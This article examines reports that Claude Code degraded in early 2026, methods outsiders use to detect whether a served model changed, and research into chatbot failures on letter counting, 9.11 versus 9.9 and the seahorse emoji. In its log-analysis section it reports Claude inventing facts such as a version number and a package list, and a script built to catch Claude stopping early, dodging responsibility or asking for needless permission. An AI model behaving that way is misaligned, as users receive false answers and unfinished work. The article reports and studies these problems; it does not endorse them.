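| Week starting | Files read per edit | What Anthropic changed that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Claude began deciding for itself how long to reason |
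| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Default effort lowered from high to medium |
| March 9 | 2.2 | Reasoning completely hidden from March 12 |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Bug that discarded earlier reasoning |
| March 30 | 1.6 | |

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, first gave Anthropic's explanation in replies to the analysis on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News. On April 23, the company published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, that traced the complaints to three changes. The earliest, on March 4, lowered the default effort (Cherny had said March 3).

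Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had gotten worse. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were based on real problems in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. But most of the fall in the table came before March 4, so the three changes can't explain that part.

Cherny pointed to the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, which he dated to February 9. From then on, the model decided how long to reason, a setting called adaptive thinking. The analysis uses January 30 to February 8 as its baseline for reasoning, so it may be comparing Opus 4.6 with an older model. Vanik was also running more sessions at once by early March, between five and ten or more across ten projects, up from at most three. This change could explain some of the later decline, but probably not February's.

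Other figures in the analysis are weak evidence. Vanik wrote a script that used a list of phrases to catch Claude trying to stop early, avoid responsibility or ask for unnecessary permission. TechRadar and others repeated his figure that it fired 173 times in 17 days after March 8 and never before. But he wrote the script because of this behavior, and added each phrase after an incident. If the script didn't exist before March 8, it couldn't have fired then. Searching the older logs for the same phrases would have made a fair comparison.

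**Hiding the reasoning made Claude worse.** The analysis opens with this claim, and its own numbers count against it. From March 5 to 12, Anthropic gradually stopped showing Claude's reasoning in the logs. Each block of reasoning still came with a coded signature, and in 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the reasoning. The analysis therefore used signatures to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning:

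| Period | Estimated median length of a block of reasoning |
|---|---|
| January 30 to February 8 | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | 720 characters |
| March 1 to 5 | 560 characters |
| March 12 onward, fully hidden | 600 characters |

The reasoning had already become much shorter before it was hidden, and it didn't shrink further afterward. This fits Cherny's statement that the change affected only the display. Users were still suspicious because the company hid the reasoning just after it had apparently become shorter.

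**Claude was reasoning less.** Users were right about this, at least for the default setting. Anthropic said it had lowered the default effort level because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The change wasn't fully secret, since Anthropic announced it in a dialog box and in its changelog, and users could reverse it. But one user who replied to Cherny didn't know about it until the quality of the output collapsed, and reported losing about a day of work. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

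**Claude skipped its reasoning even at high effort.** Cherny first told users to raise the effort setting. One user then sent in five conversations, and Cherny found that every request was already set to high. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny blamed adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. The user did, and reported more bad answers. The postmortem doesn't list this problem, so it's still unclear how common it was or whether it explains the February decline.

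**Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and that their usage limits ran out too fast.** Anthropic confirmed the first complaint and probably explained the second. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of the reasons for its earlier actions. Requests also missed the cache, which stores text the system has already processed, and Anthropic believes this used up people's limits. In Vanik's logs, the rate at which he interrupted Claude nearly doubled from March 24 to April 1 compared with the two weeks before. A bug like this would cause more interruptions, but it began two days into that period.

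The third change described in the postmortem came after the logs end. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answers. Weeks of testing had found no harm. In a later, broader set of tests, scores on one test dropped by 3%, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

Its engineers had trouble seeing these problems for some of the same reasons as in 2025. The forgetting bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most command-line sessions. InfoQ (2026) notes that staff weren't using the same builds as the public, and that the postmortem doesn't verify every claim in the log analysis.

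### The time-of-day test

The log analysis also tested the demand theory. If Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy hours, Claude should have reasoned less during the American working day. Before March 8, the estimated reasoning was about 10% longer outside working hours than during them. Afterward, it was 18% shorter outside working hours, the opposite of what the theory predicted.

The text then concludes that Anthropic was rationing after all, citing short reasoning at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time and the claim that Americans use the internet most in the evening. Evening demand may well be high, but the busy hours were chosen after looking at the results, so almost any pattern would have fit the theory.

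Its other argument is that signature length had begun to vary more by hour of day. Before March 8, the median signature was 2.6 times as long in the best hour as in the worst, and afterward it was 8.8 times as long. The second figure depends on 1 a.m., which had only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50 blocks, the ratio is again about 2.6. The remaining hours each had at least 278 blocks.

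This is weak evidence against rationing by the hour. Vanik may have given Claude different work at night, and his logs can't show whether other customers got the same treatment. Because the logs measure the length of the reasoning, they also wouldn't reveal a switch to a compressed model that reasoned at the same length.

### Saving tokens or weakening the model?

Anthropic had an obvious reason to save computing power. Before the postmortem, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that the company's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion, and that it had suffered outages and tightened usage limits at peak hours. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity, though a competitor has its own reasons to think so. After the postmortem, Anthropic acknowledged in a statement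 that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*).

None of that shows that Anthropic weakened Claude because demand was high. The company denied doing so, and some evidence supports the denial. It raised the default effort again while demand was still straining its systems, and set it even higher for the new Opus 4.7. The forgetting bug increased the computing power needed to process requests. Anthropic also openly limited how much people could use Claude at busy hours, which saves computing power without making answers worse.

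But Anthropic's denial in the postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models," is narrower than it sounds. All three changes described there were meant to reduce waiting times or the number of tokens. Before lowering the default effort, the company had found in its own tests that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence". It knowingly accepted somewhat worse answers in return for faster ones and for usage limits that lasted longer. The denial can be literally true because the model's weights didn't change, but a subscriber who never touched the setting still got less reasoning than before. Using fewer tokens helps both the user and the company, so only Anthropic's internal discussions could show whether its own costs influenced the choice.

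The timing of some problems gives some support to the theory that companies weaken old models before a release. Axios reported speculation, which Anthropic denied, that the company was moving computing power to Mythos, its next and larger model. But Anthropic did add the line that limited Claude's words as part of preparing for Opus 4.7, and that line also hurt the older Opus 4.6. The 2025 routing error sent requests to servers meant for an upcoming feature. Preparing a release means changing the systems that older models run on, so an old model can get worse by accident just before a new one arrives.

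### Claude Fable 5 and a weakening that was intended

In June 2026, Anthropic deliberately limited a model without telling users when it happened. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company backed down after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The limits were safeguards, and nothing in the episode ties them to demand. But the episode shows that a provider can covertly weaken a model for some users, so such suspicions can't be dismissed as impossible.

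Fable 5 also handed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when they triggered its safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports the effect on its score on a test called Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of the tasks were diverted. Those tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the effect of switching models. Someone who saw only the overall score would have slightly underestimated Fable 5, while a user whose work often triggered the safeguards would have had a noticeably different product.

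### Complaints about models that haven't changed

People can also become harder to please. Rzeczpospolita's *Czy inteligencja botów obniża się?* describes a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of over 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and can mark both as bad. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, a large change given that the average share was 17.1%.

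Individual voters became stricter over time, and first-time voters were also 11.6 points more critical than first-time voters a year earlier. Novelty wearing off for each user can't explain the change among first-time voters, who had probably already seen better chatbots elsewhere. The trend also held across languages and levels of difficulty, which makes it less likely that people were just asking harder questions.

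Rising standards should produce a slow increase in complaints about every old model. They don't explain a sudden jump, like the one Anthropic saw on August 29, 2025. They are a serious alternative explanation when complaints are vague and have no clear start date, as was true of many in 2026. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected a week of Reddit posts from August in which users said that Perplexity, DeepSeek, Codex and Claude were all doing less for the same money. The users were reporting impressions and had not run controlled tests.

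Later that year, more than 60% of over 1,200 voters in an Android Authority poll said Gemini had gotten worse in recent months, according to Centrum.cz's *Google má problém*. Voting was voluntary, and people with a complaint are more likely to take part. One commenter suspected that Google was giving each request less computing power, but offered no evidence. Google does have a published rule that lets paying users who reach certain limits continue with Flash-Lite, a less capable model.

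## Can outsiders tell whether a served model has changed?

When Anthropic and OpenAI investigated complaints, their engineers could search internal systems. Outsiders can only send requests and compare the answers with older ones. Even at a temperature of zero, an unchanged model can answer the same request differently.

### How other people's requests affect an answer

A user in *A question on determinism*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, blamed the rounding errors that can decide a near-tie between two tokens. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010.

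In August 2023, a blogger proposed another cause, which Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023) summarizes. Many people believed that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many smaller networks, or experts. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch. If tokens from different requests compete for the same experts, the answer to one request depends on the others. The blogger's evidence was that GPT-4, and possibly some versions of GPT-3.5, gave much more varied answers at temperature zero than OpenAI's other models. The theory predicts this difference, but the models may have differed in other ways too, and OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's design. In another forum thread, *Why the API output is inconsistent*, a user listed both explanations as the most convincing.

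People who blamed rounding usually assumed that a chip's many cores finish, and therefore add numbers, in an unpredictable order. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this part of the explanation was wrong. When the AI company's researchers repeated one large multiplication on the same chip, they got exactly the same result every time. But one row of numbers gave a different result when processed alone than when processed with 2,047 others, because the software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control.

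Thinking Machines then asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

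This experiment doesn't show why GPT-4 varied, because nobody outside OpenAI could replace its routines. But it shows that a mixture-of-experts design doesn't have to cause variation, since Qwen3-235B has that design too. GPT-4's servers may have handled experts differently, though. If each expert could accept only a limited number of tokens per batch, other people's requests would have affected the answers even with consistent arithmetic.

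Heavier traffic can change a model's answer at temperature zero through differences in rounding, so a different answer is not evidence that the company changed the model. There is also no particular reason to expect these rounding differences to make answers worse.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester has to compare many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to do this when the model's weights are public. The tester chooses some prompts, collects several answers to each from both a reference copy of the model and the API, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

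The test needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. The one that worked best counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The test statistic, an estimate of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is

average similarity of two reference answers + average similarity of two API answers − 2 × average similarity of one reference answer and one API answer

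Suppose every reference answer is "born in Queens" and every API answer is "born in Brooklyn". If each word is a token, two answers from the same source match in three positions and two from different sources match in two, so the statistic is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2. Its expected value is zero if both sources produce the same mix of answers. To get a p-value, Gao and colleagues compared the statistic with 1,000 values computed from pairs of samples that both came from the reference model.

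They first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage and an average of ten answers per prompt. The median power was 77.4%, but it depended heavily on the model and the change:

| Model | Power to detect a watermark | Power to detect 4-bit weights | Power to detect 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
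| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

(A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as coming from a particular system.) The test also reported a difference about 5% of the time when nothing had changed, so it could barely detect 8-bit weights in Llama-3.1 8B or Gemma-2 9B. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out that a company has compressed one of those models this way.

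In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (each is one model as served by one company), covering four of Meta's Llama models and nine companies. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. The researchers counted an endpoint as different only if it failed the test against both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version, so a company that had only switched to the common 16-bit format should have passed. Each audit cost less than $1.

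A failed test doesn't identify the cause. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But Perplexity's answers also varied less than the reference answers, which could happen if its servers used a lower temperature than the researchers requested. A model can also differ without being worse. Across pairs of providers, the size of the statistic explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a programming test.

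Passing doesn't prove that a model is unaltered, either. Together.ai had disclosed that it used quantization, and it passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai. The researchers state that they didn't share the results with the company before publication.)

Even the date in a prompt can cause a false alarm. The standard template for Llama 3.1 adds the current date, but Gao and colleagues could tell from the APIs' token counts that the companies had left it out. They left it out of their reference prompts too, so that they wouldn't be comparing answers to different prompts.

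A tester of a closed model has no reference weights, so she can compare its current answers only with answers she collected from the same API before the suspected change. A reseller's customer can also compare them with answers from the official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for three unofficial services that claimed to offer models from companies such as OpenAI. One service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both gave answers to math and science questions that differed statistically from those from the official API.

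### Detecting a change from one token

Running a model equality test every hour for a year would cost about $146 per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that reduces this to $0.14. It sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens, called logprobs. Logprobs vary from one request to the next, but GPT-4.1's stayed near a steady average for two weeks. The test compares the average logprobs of ten earlier replies with those of ten later ones, so at one request an hour it needs about ten hours of new data after a change.

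To measure how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, some changed by as little as one step of extra training. They calculated how often each method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would achieve 50%, while logprobs achieved 91.5%, accuracy on 100 algebra questions 87.8%, and model equality testing 67.0%.

They also monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. For six of the providers, they list 36 likely changes over about 31 endpoint-years, or more than one per endpoint per year. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and it can detect changes that no user would notice.

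The method's main limitation is that it needs the API to return logprobs. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by using the near-ties between tokens that cause outputs to vary at temperature zero.

If two tokens have scores that differ by d and no other token comes close, the formula for sampling simplifies to

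probability of the first token = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens with exactly equal scores each have a 50% probability. If a small change to the model raises the first token's score by 0.03, its probability rises to 95%. At a temperature of 1, the same change would raise it only to 51%. If the first token's score had already been higher by 2, it would be chosen practically every time at 0.01, both before and after the change. So a low temperature makes the output extremely sensitive to small changes when two tokens are nearly tied, but hides those changes when they aren't.

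The tester sends many random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. On most commercial APIs, Chauvin and colleagues found such inputs with fewer than 1,500 requests. The tester later sends the same inputs again and checks whether the mix of first tokens has changed. The method was about as accurate as using logprobs and cost roughly a thirtieth as much as other methods that use only the text. A server's batch sizes can also affect which of two almost equally likely tokens the model produces, so a large change in traffic might look like a change in the model.

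### Fifty programming tasks a day

Users mostly want to know whether a model has gotten worse, which these methods don't measure. MarginLab, which says it is independent of the AI companies, runs a public tracker for that purpose. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Anthropic's 2025 postmortem prompted the project. Each day, the tracker runs Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of programming problems, and records how many it solves.

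If the true pass rate is 50%, the 95% interval for one day extends this far on either side:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.139, or about 14 points

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the tracker's own thresholds, which are close to what this formula predicts:

| Period | Tasks | Change needed for p below 0.05, according to the tracker | 95% interval from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
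| One day | 50 | 13.8 points | 13.9 points |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 points | 5.2 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

A real drop of 14 points would cross the daily threshold only about half the time. The drop would have to be about 20 points to have an 80% chance of being detected in one day. Comparing one day with the day before is even less reliable because both results are noisy, so the difference has to be nearly 20 points just to be significant.

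In late January 2026, qwesr123 reported in the Hacker News thread *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the past month. That is above the four-week threshold, though checking the tracker every day makes a false alarm more likely. The cause is unclear because the tracker always uses the newest release of Claude Code, and any update that month could have caused the drop. The drop came before all three changes described in Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem.

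The tracker couldn't have reliably caught some of the faults that Anthropic later confirmed. The word limit placed on Claude in April, which lowered scores on one test by 3%, lasted four days. The tracker runs 200 tasks in that time, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, too wide to reliably detect a drop that small. The forgetting bug affected only sessions that had sat idle, so a program that runs each task straight through would never have triggered it.

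A second tracker, Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, plots each product's daily pass rate as candlesticks, like a stock price, with a 90% interval for each day. If both products drop on the same day, the likely cause is something they share, such as the test setup. But each candlestick opens at yesterday's rate and closes at today's, so an unchanged model would still seem to rise and fall. Over 95 days, the 90% interval would also miss the true rate on nine or ten days by chance.

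### Does the time of day matter?

The demand theory predicts that a model does worse at busy hours. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested whether the performance of a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o varied with the time of day or the day of the week. From August 5 to October 31, 2025, they sent the model the same multiple-choice question about batteries and light bulbs ten times every three hours, and scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1.

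They used a Fourier analysis, which splits a series of measurements into regular cycles of different lengths, and found six statistically significant cycles. They concluded that these cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and could together move the score by 14% of the full scale.

Their own figures suggest that most of this was noise. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so even if GPT-4o's performance never changed, averages of ten would have a variance of

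0.260² / 10 = 0.0068

The six cycles had a combined variance of 0.00139, which Tschisgale and Wulff give as 20.3% of the total, so the total is about 0.0069. Random differences between answers therefore explain nearly all the variation, and a real rhythm can't account for close to 20% of it. A small rhythm is still possible, because a variance estimated from 693 averages is uncertain by about 5%.

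Fourier analysis finds cycles even in pure noise, and the strongest ones always account for some of the variance. The researchers tested about 88 frequencies, each at the 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about four significant cycles on average. If the frequencies were independent, chance would produce six or more over a quarter of the time.

The lengths of the cycles don't provide much support either, since none was 24 hours long. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by proposing that the daily rhythm differs between weekdays and weekends, which would produce cycles of about 21 and 28 hours. They found one of 21.0 hours and one of 30.9. They acknowledge that they used only one task and didn't test whether server load was the cause, and they suggest repeating the experiment on a model that runs on a private computer.

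In a smaller check, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran the same GPT-4.1 setup on five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster on the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the API, but the average results stayed fairly stable.

Logprobs would give a much more sensitive test of the demand theory than scores on a physics question. If a company switched to a compressed model every evening, the average logprobs should shift then and return to normal overnight, and hourly requests would show the pattern within a few weeks. This would still test only the API, because the apps don't show logprobs.

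## Why did chatbots stumble on "strawberry", 9.11 and the seahorse emoji?

In 2024 and 2025, users found chatbot mistakes that anyone could check with one question. Chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry" and answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and that there is a seahorse emoji. The popular explanations were about what happens inside the model between the question and the answer, so researchers tested them by splitting words differently, switching off parts of open models, and reading predictions from a model's middle layers.

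### Letters and tokens

The usual explanation for why chatbots miscount the r's in "strawberry" is that a language model receives tokens instead of letters. The word might arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", and the numbers that represent those tokens don't show how many r's they contain. These are ordinary tokens, so the fault differs from the one behind " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token that models had hardly trained on.

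Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested this explanation on GPT-4o, which had made the mistake, and on eight smaller open models. They drew 500 words at random, picked a letter from each, and asked how often it occurred. They reasoned that if tokens were hiding the letters, accuracy should rise when a model receives the letters separately. They put spaces, dashes or commas between the letters, and scrambled or altered the words so that the tokenizer would break them into smaller pieces. In another test, they forced the tokenizer to produce one token per letter. None of the changes to the words helped every model, and with single-letter tokens the models did about as well as before or worse. Xu and Ma concluded that tokenization was not the cause.

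That conclusion is too strong. To count letters, a model has to identify the letters in the word and keep a tally. Separating the letters helps only with the first step, so a model that can't keep a tally internally will fail either way.

Step-by-step reasoning helps with both. It raised accuracy across all four of Xu and Ma's letter tasks and brought GPT-4o close to 100%. In one example, Llama 3 answered at once that "confusable" has two a's. When told to reason first, it wrote out c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e and correctly counted one. The model could evidently spell a word it had received as tokens. But writing the word out also gave it separate letters to count, so the example doesn't show which step had failed before.

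In Tang and colleagues' GlitchPatch experiments, a better choice of tokens fixed most failures on tasks that included spelling and counting characters, which is evidence that tokens matter. But they started with tokens that a model had already failed on and searched for an alternative that worked, whereas Xu and Ma treated all their words the same way. The two results are compatible if the way a word is split causes some miscounts but splitting every word into letters doesn't fix miscounts in general.

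### Always answering "one"

Unlike "strawberry", most of the test words also contained the letter being counted only once. The letter occurred 1.22 times on average and never less than once, so at least 78% of the words must have contained it exactly once. A program that always answered "one" would have beaten all eight open models, which scored between 27% and 61%. These models therefore gave some other number for many of the words that contained the letter once.

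The question itself may be part of the reason, since people seldom ask how many a's a word has if there is only one. Xu and Ma concluded that the failures had nothing to do with phrasing, but their own results for six wordings suggest otherwise:

| Wording | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| How many r's in the word "strawberry"? | 82.4% | 34.6% |
| How many times does the letter "r" appear in the word "strawberry"? | 91.6% | 26.4% |
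| Can you count the number of r's in "strawberry"? | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| How many r's can be found in "strawberry"? | 91.2% | 24.6% |
| How often does the letter "r" show up in the word "strawberry"? | 93.4% | 40.4% |
| A longer prompt written by Claude | 85.2% | 22.4% |

The researchers filled in a different word and letter each time. The original wording scored the worst of the six for GPT-4o. For Llama 3, the best wording scored more than twice as high as the worst. Wording plainly affects the count, but no wording was best for both models, which is a good reason not to recommend one.

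Xu and Ma tested two other explanations. One is that models see too little text spelled out letter by letter. They gave models film reviews and tweets spelled out this way, and the models judged the sentiment almost as well as in ordinary text. This is weak evidence about counting, because a model can recognize "terrible" from its letters without knowing how many r's it has. Training Llama 3 on 10,000 letter-counting examples raised its score from 34.6% to 70.4%, but the examples included written reasoning, so the model may mainly have learned to reason before answering.

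The other explanation, based on a theoretical result, is that words with many different letters are harder. When Xu and Ma kept word length fixed, the number of different letters had no clear effect on accuracy. When they varied the length, accuracy began to drop at around ten letters, the length of "strawberry".

Their GPT-4o snapshot dates from May 2024. Many newer chatbots reason before they answer, which fixed the problem for GPT-4o, so they should have much less trouble with a single word. Asking about "strawberry" again wouldn't prove this, because the question and its answer have since spread across the web and probably into training text. However, the GlitchPatch study found that recent open models still make mistakes with letters.

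Models also still miscount long lists. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how long a list could get before seven model configurations began to miscount it. The limit was about the same whether a model answered in digits or in words. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 wrong answers in digits and 31 of its 62 wrong answers in words. For example, it answered "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297. These results show that a recent model can miscount even when the task doesn't require it to see the letters inside a word.

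### A version, a date or a verse

The claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 would make sense if these weren't decimals. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, September 11 comes after September 9, and verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 9. The web is full of software versions, dates and Bible references, so people guessed that chatbots were confusing the decimals with one of these.

In October 2024, the research lab Transluce tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that makes the same kind of mistake with 9.8 and 9.11. A language model contains many thousands of neurons, small units that each produce one number, called the neuron's activity, for each token the model reads. Transluce had built a tool that lists the most active neurons and describes what each one seems to respond to. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had trained another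 language model to write these descriptions for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. During the comparison, neurons linked to dates and Bible verses were active. When Transluce suppressed them, Llama gave the right answer.

A LessWrong user tried the same thing with letter counting and described it in a comment on Transluce's announcement, *introducing transluce a letter from the founders*. Asked "How many rs are in berry?", Llama answered zero. The user found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. If the model had read "rs" as money, its mistake had little to do with letters being hidden inside the token "berry".

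### What suppression proves

If suppressing some neurons changes the answer, the answer depended on them. That is better evidence than finding them active, since a neuron can respond to a number without affecting the answer. But it doesn't prove that Llama processed a decimal as a Bible verse.

One problem is that the question has only two possible answers, so if the model is nearly undecided, almost any disturbance might tip it toward the right one. A tester should therefore suppress an equal number of other active neurons and see whether that corrects the answer just as often. She should also include pairs such as 9.8 and 9.91, where the longer decimal is larger. If Llama starts getting those wrong, the suppression has only changed which answer it tends to give.

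The neuron descriptions may also be too narrow. Choi and colleagues found them about as good as a human expert's by automated measures, but a neuron described as responding to Bible verses might respond to any two small numbers separated by a punctuation mark. It would then be active for versions, dates and decimals alike, and suppressing it couldn't show which of these, if any, the model was treating the numbers as.

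A sharper test would use questions for which the suspected reading is correct, such as whether version 9.8 or version 9.11 is newer. If the neurons make Llama treat 9.11 as a version number, suppressing them should fix the decimal question and also make the model worse at the version question. It would be hard to explain both effects as a chance result of disturbing the model.

### The same numbers in a different prompt

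Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the same Llama model could get the same comparison right without changes to its neurons. Llama said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.8 when the prompt used the labels "Q:" and "A:", but it chose 9.8 when the prompt was plain text ending in "Answer:".

This is a problem for every explanation that refers only to the numbers. The Bible's verse numbering doesn't depend on how the question is laid out. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake to "9.11" often being split into the tokens "9", "." and "11", which leads the model to compare 11 with 9. That explanation has the same problem, because the tokens for the two numbers were presumably the same in both layouts. Either explanation could still be part of the cause, but something about the layout has to trigger the mistake.

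Sandoval also tried other pairs in the question-and-answer layout:

| Pair | Larger if the part after the point is a whole number | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.11 | Wrong |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.11 | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.12 | Right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.85 | Right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.25 | Right |

A model that read decimals as version numbers, or compared the tokens after the point, should get all five pairs wrong. Llama got only two wrong, and both involve a number ending in ".11". The number 11 might be special, perhaps because of its association with the September 11 attacks, but five pairs are far too few to tell.

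To find out where the layout made a difference, Sandoval looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model brings in information from other positions in the text. Copying the attention output in layer 10 of 32 from the working prompt into the failing one fixed the answer. Copying it the other way caused the mistake. Both effects together are better evidence than suppression alone, because general damage to the model might spoil a right answer but would be unlikely to repair a wrong one.

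The study has weaknesses. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but at a temperature of zero the trials were mostly repetitions of the same calculation. The repair also failed for 10.9 and 10.11, the only other pair that needed it. Some of the finer claims contradict each other. Sandoval writes in one part of the introduction that the repair needs all 32 attention heads, the parallel parts of the mechanism, and in another that any eight even-numbered heads are enough.

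Another possibility is that models store numbers digit by digit instead of as quantities. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in one digit, it made about as many mistakes whether that was the units, tens or hundreds digit. A model working with quantities should make fewer mistakes comparing 121 with 171 than comparing 121 with 122. But storing digits doesn't by itself explain the 9.11 mistake, because comparing 9.8 and 9.11 digit by digit from the left gives the right answer, as 8 is greater than 1 in the first decimal place.

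Models may also contain information about which number is larger but fail to use it. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the larger of two numbers from a model's internal activity. The models' answers generally got worse as the numbers got longer, but the classifiers stayed much more accurate. This fits the suppression experiments, in which taking something away was enough to produce the right answer. But a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so its success doesn't show why the model's answer is wrong.

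Transluce and Sandoval used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, as a stand-in for the commercial chatbots that had made the 9.11 mistake famous. Their experiments can't show whether those chatbots made it for the same reason as Llama, or whether today's leading chatbots make it. *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, from August 2026, still lists it among the most pervasive number errors.

### An emoji that doesn't exist

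Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has never included a seahorse. On September 6, 2025, according to *Seahorse Benchmark*, a user posted on X that ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, couldn't grasp this. When people asked for the emoji, the chatbot often said that it existed, produced a fish or a horse, apologized for the mistake and tried again, sometimes many times. Futurism took this as a sign that ChatGPT makes up facts to please its users. *Seahorse Benchmark* soon tested other models too, and one early release of the benchmark needed only 360 API calls, which cost 61 cents.

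A wish to please doesn't explain why the chatbot got stuck, since a single confident wrong answer would have been just as pleasing. One fault is that the model treats the nonexistent seahorse emoji as real, and another is that it then can't produce the emoji or stop trying.

Theia Vogel, whose joke about tipping ChatGPT had led to the first test of tips, investigated the seahorse emoji. In *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Vogel offers two possible reasons for the model's belief that the emoji exists. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, so the model may have picked up the belief from their writing. Or it may have generalized from the many sea animals that do have emoji. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

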